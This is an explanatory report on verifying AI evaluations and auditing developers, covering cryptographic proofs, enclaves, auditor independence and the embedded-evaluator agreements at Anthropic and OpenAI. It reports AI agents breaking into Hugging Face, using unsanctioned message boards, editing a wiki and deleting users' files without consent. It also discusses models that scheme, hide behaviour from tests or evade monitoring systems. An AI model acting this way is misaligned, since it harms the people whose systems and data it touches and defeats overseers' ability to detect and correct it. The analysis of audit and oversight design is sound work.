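This software needed too much time and memory to be used on any serious language model. The largest one that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, and a single proof took about 46 minutes. The developer also needed a 219-gigabyte key to make the proof, although a reader could check the proof in under three seconds. Since each token needs its own proof, a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 16 days if the proofs ran one after another. *NanoZK* (2026) found that the same toolkit ran out of memory on a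 64-gigabyte machine even when the model was narrower than the smallest GPT-2. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, was built for language models. According to Solberg, it proved single runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes.

As recently as February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that zero-knowledge proofs were infeasible for large models. Newer systems have made that judgement out of date. The table's figures come from different hardware and tasks, so they show only the rough scale of progress.

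| System | Model | Reported cost | Hides the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary processing of the prompt | Yes |

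Sable would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor to prove 500 answers of 4,096 tokens each, including the questions. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer, but Solberg puts its price at 6.4 cents, so the whole test would cost about $32, which is cheap for a benchmark. However, each proof reveals something about the model's parameters, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters completely. He recommends Sable for models whose parameters are already public.

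Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the parameters secret. Solberg, who has a competing system, reports that by default each FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage. That could be enough for a multiple-choice test, but it would not be enough for a long chain of reasoning in which words are chosen with some randomness, because FlashProve does not check random choices.

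Both systems also prove the result of a modified model, because proofs need whole-number arithmetic and the developer has to convert the model first. The converted version behaves slightly differently. Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two other models scored 1.4 to 1.7 points lower on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer with a one-point lead would have good reason to object to being tested this way.

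### Checking only a sample

Some researchers reduce the work involved by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied this method to a 70-billion-parameter model, though in a single run. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a sampling system that works without converting the original model. So far it has produced such proofs for much smaller models, and Song lists part of the argument that it preserves secrecy as unfinished.

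A company facing random checks could retry until the sample missed the bad part, much as a developer can retest a model until it gets a lucky score. Song accounts for as many as 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the calculation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 2⁻⁴¹.

Sampled proofs can miss smaller amounts of cheating. Under Song's default settings, a company can skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens in a response, and still pass every time. Song chose these limits to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, which usually corrupts nearly everything. But a company could improve its benchmark score by changing only 1% of the tokens, for example by replacing a B with a C at the end of a 100-token answer. Lowering the limit to 10% would raise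 the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and still not guarantee that anyone caught this change. Sampled proofs are therefore more useful to customers worried about being served a cheaper model than to readers of a leaderboard.

### Running the test in a sealed processor

A secure processor can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. Hardware attestation is the processor's signed statement about which program it ran. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), uses an enclave to test a model for an auditor and a developer who do not trust each other.

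The enclave starts from a public program and signs a statement identifying it. After both sides check the signature, the developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a record containing that result and the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program, and this record goes into a public log.

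This hides the questions from the developer and the parameters from the auditor. It addresses the problem that led the ARC Prize Foundation to call its main test set "semi-private".

Secure hardware requires everyone to trust its maker, which was Amazon's cloud division in the prototype. Anyone who extracted the signing key could forge results, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. They suggest repeating the test on hardware from different makers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But then a single broken enclave could leak the questions or the model. Song adds that attestation ties the test to particular chips and does not extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI processors. For many developers the obvious supplier is Nvidia, which would then be certifying models that compete with its own.

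The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' paper, using an enclave costs about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor. The paper gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the expense comes from not using a graphics processor, since the enclave itself only roughly doubles the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on graphics processors that support attestation, but they had not built this version. These chips also could not yet securely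 share one model between them, which matters because the largest models need many chips.

The enclave's compressed model was also less accurate than the full model run on the graphics processor, partly because of the compression. A further signed statement can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

### What states would need from each other

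In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the same problem between governments. They name three difficulties: ensuring that the right model is tested, protecting each side's secrets, and having a test that measures what it should. Enclaves could help with the first two if they run only code that both sides have approved and the tested model's fingerprint matches the deployed model's. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. A rival company is usually a weaker attacker, so the technology may be good enough for developers sooner than for governments.

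They offer no technical remedy for the third difficulty. The science of evaluation is still young, and a secure test is not much use if it measures the wrong thing.

They also argue that physical access can often stand in for technology that doesn't exist yet. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches one such design, which relies on guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring, repeats calculations on separate hardware, and does not treat signing keys as the only defence. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Developers might accept this for a high-stakes agreement, but it would be a heavy burden for an ordinary benchmark.

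### Is the model on sale the one that took the test?

A proven score belongs to the model with fingerprint M, but a customer who uses a model over the internet sees only text and cannot tell which parameters produced it. Song lists ways a provider could secretly save money, including using a smaller model at busy times, compressing the model more heavily, keeping less of the conversation in memory and reducing the amount of reasoning. A developer may also release a different version from the one it submitted for ranking, as happened with the Llama 4 launch.

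South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge an answer they have already received, which the provider would then have to prove model M could have produced. If the provider used another model for 10% of its answers, 22 random challenges would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Schnabl and colleagues would instead run the released model in an enclave, which signs every reply and links it to the audited score.

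A less resource-intensive method, *TOPLOC*, stores a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. But a checker needs the model's parameters, so the method suits open models, or closed models whose developer trusts a custodian with the parameters.

A score can have a proof without any of these checks being done. Where the provider does not offer them, customers need a contract that names the fingerprint of the model they are buying and requires the provider to announce every change. The custodian should also have the right to buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat the test without notice. It would need new questions, because a provider that recognised the old ones could send them to the better model.

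### What the proofs leave out

If proofs made it impossible to alter a score, a dishonest developer would cheat another way. In the two-developer model, a proof that exposes every altered score adds little if the developer can gain as much by contaminating the training data and outsiders catch that only one time in ten.

A proof of a score starts from the finished parameters and does not show what data the model was trained on, so a model that had memorised the test would still receive a valid proof of its inflated score. If the developer publishes M before the custodian writes the questions, the model cannot have trained on them, but readers have to trust the custodian about when it wrote them.

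Researchers are also working on proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of what a model trains on. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists, so enforcing rules about the scale of training depends on what companies report. Even with a complete proof of training, someone would still have to judge whether the data contained reworded test questions. An outside auditor would need the right to search the data for test questions and close copies. A named executive should also sign a statement that the company knows of none, and be liable if it is false.

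A proof also can't show that a score reflects the model's full ability. It certifies only the calculation that took place, so a developer that held its model back on a test of dangerous abilities would get a properly certified low score. Independent specialists therefore have to choose the tools and settings themselves and spend time trying to get a higher score. They should also compare the score with the developer's internal ones, and the developer should be legally required to disclose any higher score it knows of.

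Finally, a tamper-evident log protects only the entries people put in it. A developer can follow federal advice on keeping logs and still leave out an embarrassing event, and the root will look normal. Software that numbers every test run before it starts would reveal some omissions as gaps in the sequence, but a run on a computer outside the system would get no number and so leave no gap.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could account for its chips' time to show that too little remains for a hidden, forbidden training run. This method would be much less useful for finding discarded benchmark results, because a test that occupies one chip for a day is too small to notice in a data centre with thousands of chips.

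Finding missing entries therefore requires both a legal duty to record events and inspectors who compare the log with outside evidence, such as cloud bills, victims' complaints and staff interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. In the German wiki case, an inspector could have checked whether the public edits by OpenAI's agents had matching entries in the company's log.

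## Can outside auditors report freely on the companies that let them in?

An auditor who searches a developer's logs for missing entries helps outsiders only if they learn what the auditor found. At present the developer usually chooses the auditor, decides which logs to open and has some control over the published report. In the two-developer model, the detection probability q is therefore the chance that the auditor finds the tampering multiplied by the chance that the auditor can publish the finding. Suppose an auditor would find half of all tampering, but the developer could keep 70% of those findings out of the report. Then q = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is below the 0.21 needed to keep the developer with δ = 0.76 honest. If the auditor could publish freely, q would be 0.5.

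### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it, because the company can hire someone more lenient next year. Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

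The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team also did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the second team's.

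Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit, which is where someone inventing a passing reading would put it. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. The legal limits had not changed, but the regulator was now receiving more accurate readings, and the plants audited under the new rules cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

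A little arithmetic shows why the reforms might work. Suppose an unfavourable report costs the auditor future business worth V with probability d, while a false report brings a penalty L if a back-check exposes it, which happens with probability b. The auditor does better by being honest if

b × L ≥ d × V

With V = 100, d = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the penalty has to be at least 150. Random assignment and central payment bring d close to zero, because the plant can no longer dismiss the auditor or withhold the fee. Back-checks raise b. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment does not cleanly show how much each contributed.

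An AI evaluator that depends on a developer faces much the same temptation, but the remedies are harder to copy. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but no instrument measures how likely a model is to evade its developer's control. Back-checks would still work for the parts of an audit that someone else can repeat. For instance, a second evaluator could search a random tenth of the same logs or rerun some of the tests.

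Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can currently examine the most advanced models, though drawing lots among even three or four would weaken a developer's control over the choice. More importantly, Gujarat's regulator could require plants to accept an audit and could punish the ones that polluted. AI developers mostly invite their evaluators, so a company that disliked the auditor it was assigned could decline to take part. The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, but the 80% figure is not a forecast for AI.

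### An auditor that takes no fee

METR's policy of refusing payment avoids part of this conflict, but its investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much control a company can still have over its auditor. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports both the terms of their work and the results.

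OpenAI originally planned for the auditors to spend two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. After they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had put the datasets together, it invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, and on 15 and 16 August OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The visits totalled six days.

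If the researchers had accepted the first dataset, readers could not have known what it lacked. The final one had about 1,300 transcripts. If one relevant transcript in 500 shows some kind of misconduct, a random sample of that size has a 93% chance of containing at least one example. A sample the company selects could contain none, however large it is. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left out transcripts to hide them, and Wijk and colleagues praised its willingness to share more. But an auditor who reports finding no sign of misconduct has to know how the company chose the data.

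The transcripts were also so long that the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). With more time on site, the researchers could have checked more of that output themselves.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The company later said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the investigation and lists other subjects that the agreement excluded: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate.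 OpenAI had the most to lose on those subjects. The report states these limits clearly, but someone who hears only that independent researchers investigated the attack may assume that they examined all of it.

The researchers were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. The researchers paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

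OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of these credits. That is a large gift to a researcher, but it is only about 0.6% of the around $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August it had raised in six months. Access to OpenAI's internal records is worth more to METR than the credits, because no other donor can supply it.

Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on good relations with the companies, that they worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that these concerns influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Refusing a fee does not remove this kind of dependence. They stand by their main conclusions. Few auditors admit this much, and the admission makes the report easier to trust, although readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have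 been harsher.

Another review at OpenAI that summer combined broader access with less freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any removals. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

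A company may well show an auditor more if it controls what the auditor can publish. Engineers can use a private report to fix a fault, but customers and rival companies learn little from it.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

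Neither phrase settles who may remove what from a report. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter with more precise terms. More than 100 people signed it at first, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the number later passed 200. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) sets out five conditions:

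1. **Independence.** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment depends on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
2. **Several evaluators.** Each company admits more than one organisation, with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
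4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including by suing them, and their funding does not depend on pleasing it.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

Like the Gujarat reforms, these conditions are meant to keep an auditor's income from depending on its verdict. The company still chooses its auditors, although admitting several would make it harder to rely on one lenient auditor.

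Many of the signatories work for evaluators, which stand to gain prestige and funding if every developer has to admit them. This is a reason to read their case for embedding with some care, but not to doubt the individual conditions, because most of those would restrict the evaluators too.

The signatories want such terms standardised and enforced, and cite the AEF-1 standard as an example. Early users include METR, the AI research laboratory Transluce and SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats. SecureBio has expanded the standard into its own practices, which it follows in every model assessment. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models might secretly work against their developers, has its own rules on conflicts of interest. It excludes employees from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

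Even under a published standard, an evaluator may not have the final say over what it discloses. The signatories cite METR's assessment of several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, as a case of early adoption. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Other audits could copy the assessment's timing. METR designed it to take place periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model, so a launch date puts less pressure on the result.

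### Negotiating the right to publish

The pledges left the details to private talks. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, a reasonable concern since the same people may assess several developers. But a company's secrets can also be evidence of risk. For example, how a developer rewards a model in training is valuable to competitors, but it also matters to anyone checking whether the training encouraged cheating.

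The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The monitoring could make other staff less candid. The ban would do the most harm if it applied to whole organisations, because each organisation would then depend on a single developer for access. METR has since made agreements with both companies, so they have apparently not imposed such a ban on it.

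Both companies disputed that they censor evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. These statements can all be true, because a company with no right to approve a report may still be able to classify most of the evidence in it as confidential.

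Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Until a law or an agreed standard guarantees that access, the company being evaluated can withdraw it.

Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, which raised a more conventional conflict of interest. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large companies, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 employees to use them. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, it could hurt a product its parent company sells.

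Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical, and there is no evidence that the partnership has affected its work. But the open letter rules out significant other business between an evaluator and the company it assesses. That should include a parent company's business, because otherwise a consulting firm could meet the condition by putting its evaluators in a subsidiary.

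### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its terms for METR on 15 October. The company gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, Reuters reported. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Only METR has the highest level, which adds access close to an employee's. SecureBio started at the lowest level, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

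OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In the table, "unclear" marks terms that the press accounts don't specify.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
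| **Scope** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed safety claims | OpenAI chose the training run; METR sets priorities within it | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| **Payment** | None, by METR's usual policy | Unclear | None, by METR's usual policy | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Veto** | None over METR's findings | None over a finding just because it is unfavourable, but see staff interviews | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
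| **Redactions** | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Staff interviews** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo needs a formal attestation or independent proof before publishing | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear |

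METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the conditions in the open letter. The largest exception is that METR can't see model architecture, which a senior employee assessing the same risks might be able to see. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the balance of power, because a bank can't expel an inspector whose authority comes from the law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

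An auditor's right to dispute redactions publicly is important because it gives the company a reason to limit them. If METR can announce that Anthropic removed something and that METR disagreed with the removal, readers can draw their own conclusions. Under the terms of the summer monitoring exercise at OpenAI, readers might not have been able to tell an improper redaction from no redaction.

OpenAI's terms drew immediate criticism. Mother Jones reported that many AI researchers thought the assessors lacked the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI often approves individual assessors and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. In a footnote to its announcement, the company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar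 questions. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses, but the criticism rests largely on statements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion with more sympathy for the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he welcomed the choice of evaluators and the work they would do, but wrote that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger commitment. He hoped the agreements would be a step toward meeting it.

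OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the company as saying that assessors would get some of the same resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and discussions with the responsible engineers, depending on what each evaluation needed. OpenAI expects to add more embedded assessments and argues that different investigations call for different arrangements. This is a fair point about the table, since a narrow study does not need access to everything, but it does not explain why OpenAI should choose whom the assessors interview.

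"Some of the same resources" is also less than an employee's access, so on the published terms the critics are right about the pledge. Altman's promise named no date, and OpenAI may still fulfil it. Until then, the pledge is a good example for his rivals of how a company can promise more in public than it writes into the contract.

Goodfire's work hardly counts as an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve their models, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The work may make the models safer, but it does not make Goodfire another independent check on OpenAI.

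The evaluators also accepted less than some of their own people had asked for. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter calling for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Two months later, Transluce agreed to work with material and staff that OpenAI had approved in advance. Accepting partial access is defensible, because refusing might have meant no outside review at all. But the conditions are hard for evaluators acting separately to enforce, because if one holds out for better terms, the developer can invite another.

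### What employees can tell an auditor

Documents and logs often make sense only after somebody explains them, and an employee may know about a discarded test that is missing from the logs. Auditors therefore need to talk with staff, and staff need to know that they will not lose their jobs for talking.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ reports both sides' accounts.

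Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke it.

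OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a company statement that its investigation had confirmed the three mishandled information outside established procedures. The three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and external ones. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

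Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The company has not published the evidence from its investigation, and METR declined to comment. The accounts may be partly compatible, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an auditor. Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them could have known what happened.

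The effect on other employees depends less on who is right than on what they have heard. Anyone at OpenAI whom an evaluator wants to interview now knows that METR's main technical contact lost his job and says this was because of how he dealt with METR. Korbak and his colleagues warned that the dismissals were discouraging others from speaking. If twelve employees know about an act of tampering and each one's chance of revealing it falls from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of a leak falls from about 22% to about 6%.

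The open letter protects evaluators from retaliation but does not specifically protect the employees who talk to them. A company could close this gap fairly easily by giving each employee who works with an evaluator a written list of what they may share, and by having someone outside the management chain review any dismissal connected with that work. The review would also let a company show that it had dismissed an employee for good reason without publishing the confidential details. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported.

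Under unusual terms in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish something it learned in an employee interview only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, the terms Mowshowitz quotes let Apollo tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it confirms. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers discarded several bad test results, and no log of them survives. OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and readers would learn only that it had declined to confirm something. They might suspect serious misconduct or assume a dispute over trade secrets. The rule would work better if Apollo could at least state the subject of each refusal.

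### Testing a stated claim

Apollo also has a more precise task than assessing whether OpenAI's models are safe. It will test four claims about whether the models try to subvert their developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward the models for doing so, that strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it, that the models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

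Apollo will first examine the claim about training, then the rest, and will publish a report on each stage. Both reports will cover Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

An evaluator might test the claim about training by searching the records for cases where a model got a high reward after deceiving a supervisor. One such case would count against the claim, though it would not prove that the finished model is deceptive. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is not enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It recommends also examining earlier versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in developers accepting the argument. The argument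 is still plausible, because a model that has learned to hide its behaviour may perform well in every final test.

The claims also depend on each other. Suppose a model attempted subversion three times during internal use. If the monitoring system catches 90% of attempts, the chance that it misses all three is 0.1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is 51%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the model attempted no subversion until Apollo has tested the claim that OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning.

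This method helps with credible commitment because the company states its position before the auditor looks. That makes it harder for either side to switch to an easier question after seeing the evidence, just as a hash commitment prevents a custodian from changing the test. If Apollo finds a claim false, readers will also know exactly what OpenAI got wrong.

But the wording of the claims matters. A claim about internal use does not cover what the models do for customers. "Strong" tests could mean almost anything unless Apollo and OpenAI agree in advance how hard the testers should try, and testers might provoke any model into misbehaving with a strange enough scenario. A developer could also propose only claims that it already expects to hold up. Apollo's four claims are broad enough to be informative, and the companies could reduce this risk in future by letting evaluators add their own.

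### What evaluators have published so far

On 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications included no report that METR attributed to its new employee-level access at Anthropic. The list did include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but METR had written such reviews before it had that access. The list is incomplete, since it omits a proposal METR published on 14 October. Anthropic had also announced the arrangement less than six weeks earlier, so it was too soon to suspect that anyone was holding a report back.

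The summary of the summer monitoring exercise at OpenAI, published on 22 October, is therefore the nearest thing to a test of whether embedded work leads to change. METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its safeguards in use. The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. A return visit to check them would have been a small addition to the agreement, and the public would have learned from it whether the audit had made a difference.

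Apollo's team is due to spend four months at OpenAI. If the work began when OpenAI announced the agreement, it should end around March 2027. The evaluators and companies could now publish a due date for each report and a limit on how long redaction may take. Readers would then notice if a report was late, and the evaluator could say whether it was still writing or waiting for the company.

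## How complete are incident records, and what would make them complete?

Auditors spend a few weeks or months at a developer, but its models run every day. An incident that happens between audits enters the record only if someone notices it, decides it matters and tells somebody outside the company.

### From an event to an entry

Suppose an agent under test posts a message on a stranger's website. The developer's software saves a transcript of the run, but a large developer produces far more transcripts than its staff can read. If a monitoring program or an employee flags this transcript, a safety team judges how serious the event is. Managers and lawyers may then decide whether to tell the website's owner, a regulator or the public. The event can go unreported at any of these steps. The owner may notice the message first, but then has to work out whose agent wrote it.

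Two public databases collect incidents that have been publicly reported. The AI Incident Database is run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an event, normally with a link to a published report, and editors decide whether to accept it. They group all the articles about one event under a single number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that searches the news automatically. A typical OECD entry is *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Its AI-generated text classifies the event as an incident because the news article "explicitly states" that the model deleted users' files and databases without consent, so an error in the article would carry over to the entry.

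Neither database can include an incident that nobody disclosed. People who lose their files complain, and journalists write about it, but when an agent misbehaves inside its developer's own network, there are no customers to complain. The databases therefore probably overrepresent failures of widely used products and underrepresent failures in training and testing.

| Record | Who enters an event | How an event can be lost, delayed or softened |
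|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a source, if the editors agree | Nobody has written about it, or the article repeats the company's wording |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | As above, or the software misses or misclassifies the story |
| A company's own reports | Its safety staff and managers | They judge it too minor, wait for an investigation to finish, or choose a flattering explanation |
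| Reports to a government | The company | It falls below the legal threshold, or the government keeps the report confidential |

A company could also abuse an open database by filing false reports about a rival, or by filing every trivial failure of the rival's models and none of its own. No AI developer is publicly known to have done either. Inventing an incident is difficult because each report needs a published source, but a company could brief a journalist against a competitor, and readers of the resulting entry would not know it had. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't do this.

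### What OpenAI left out

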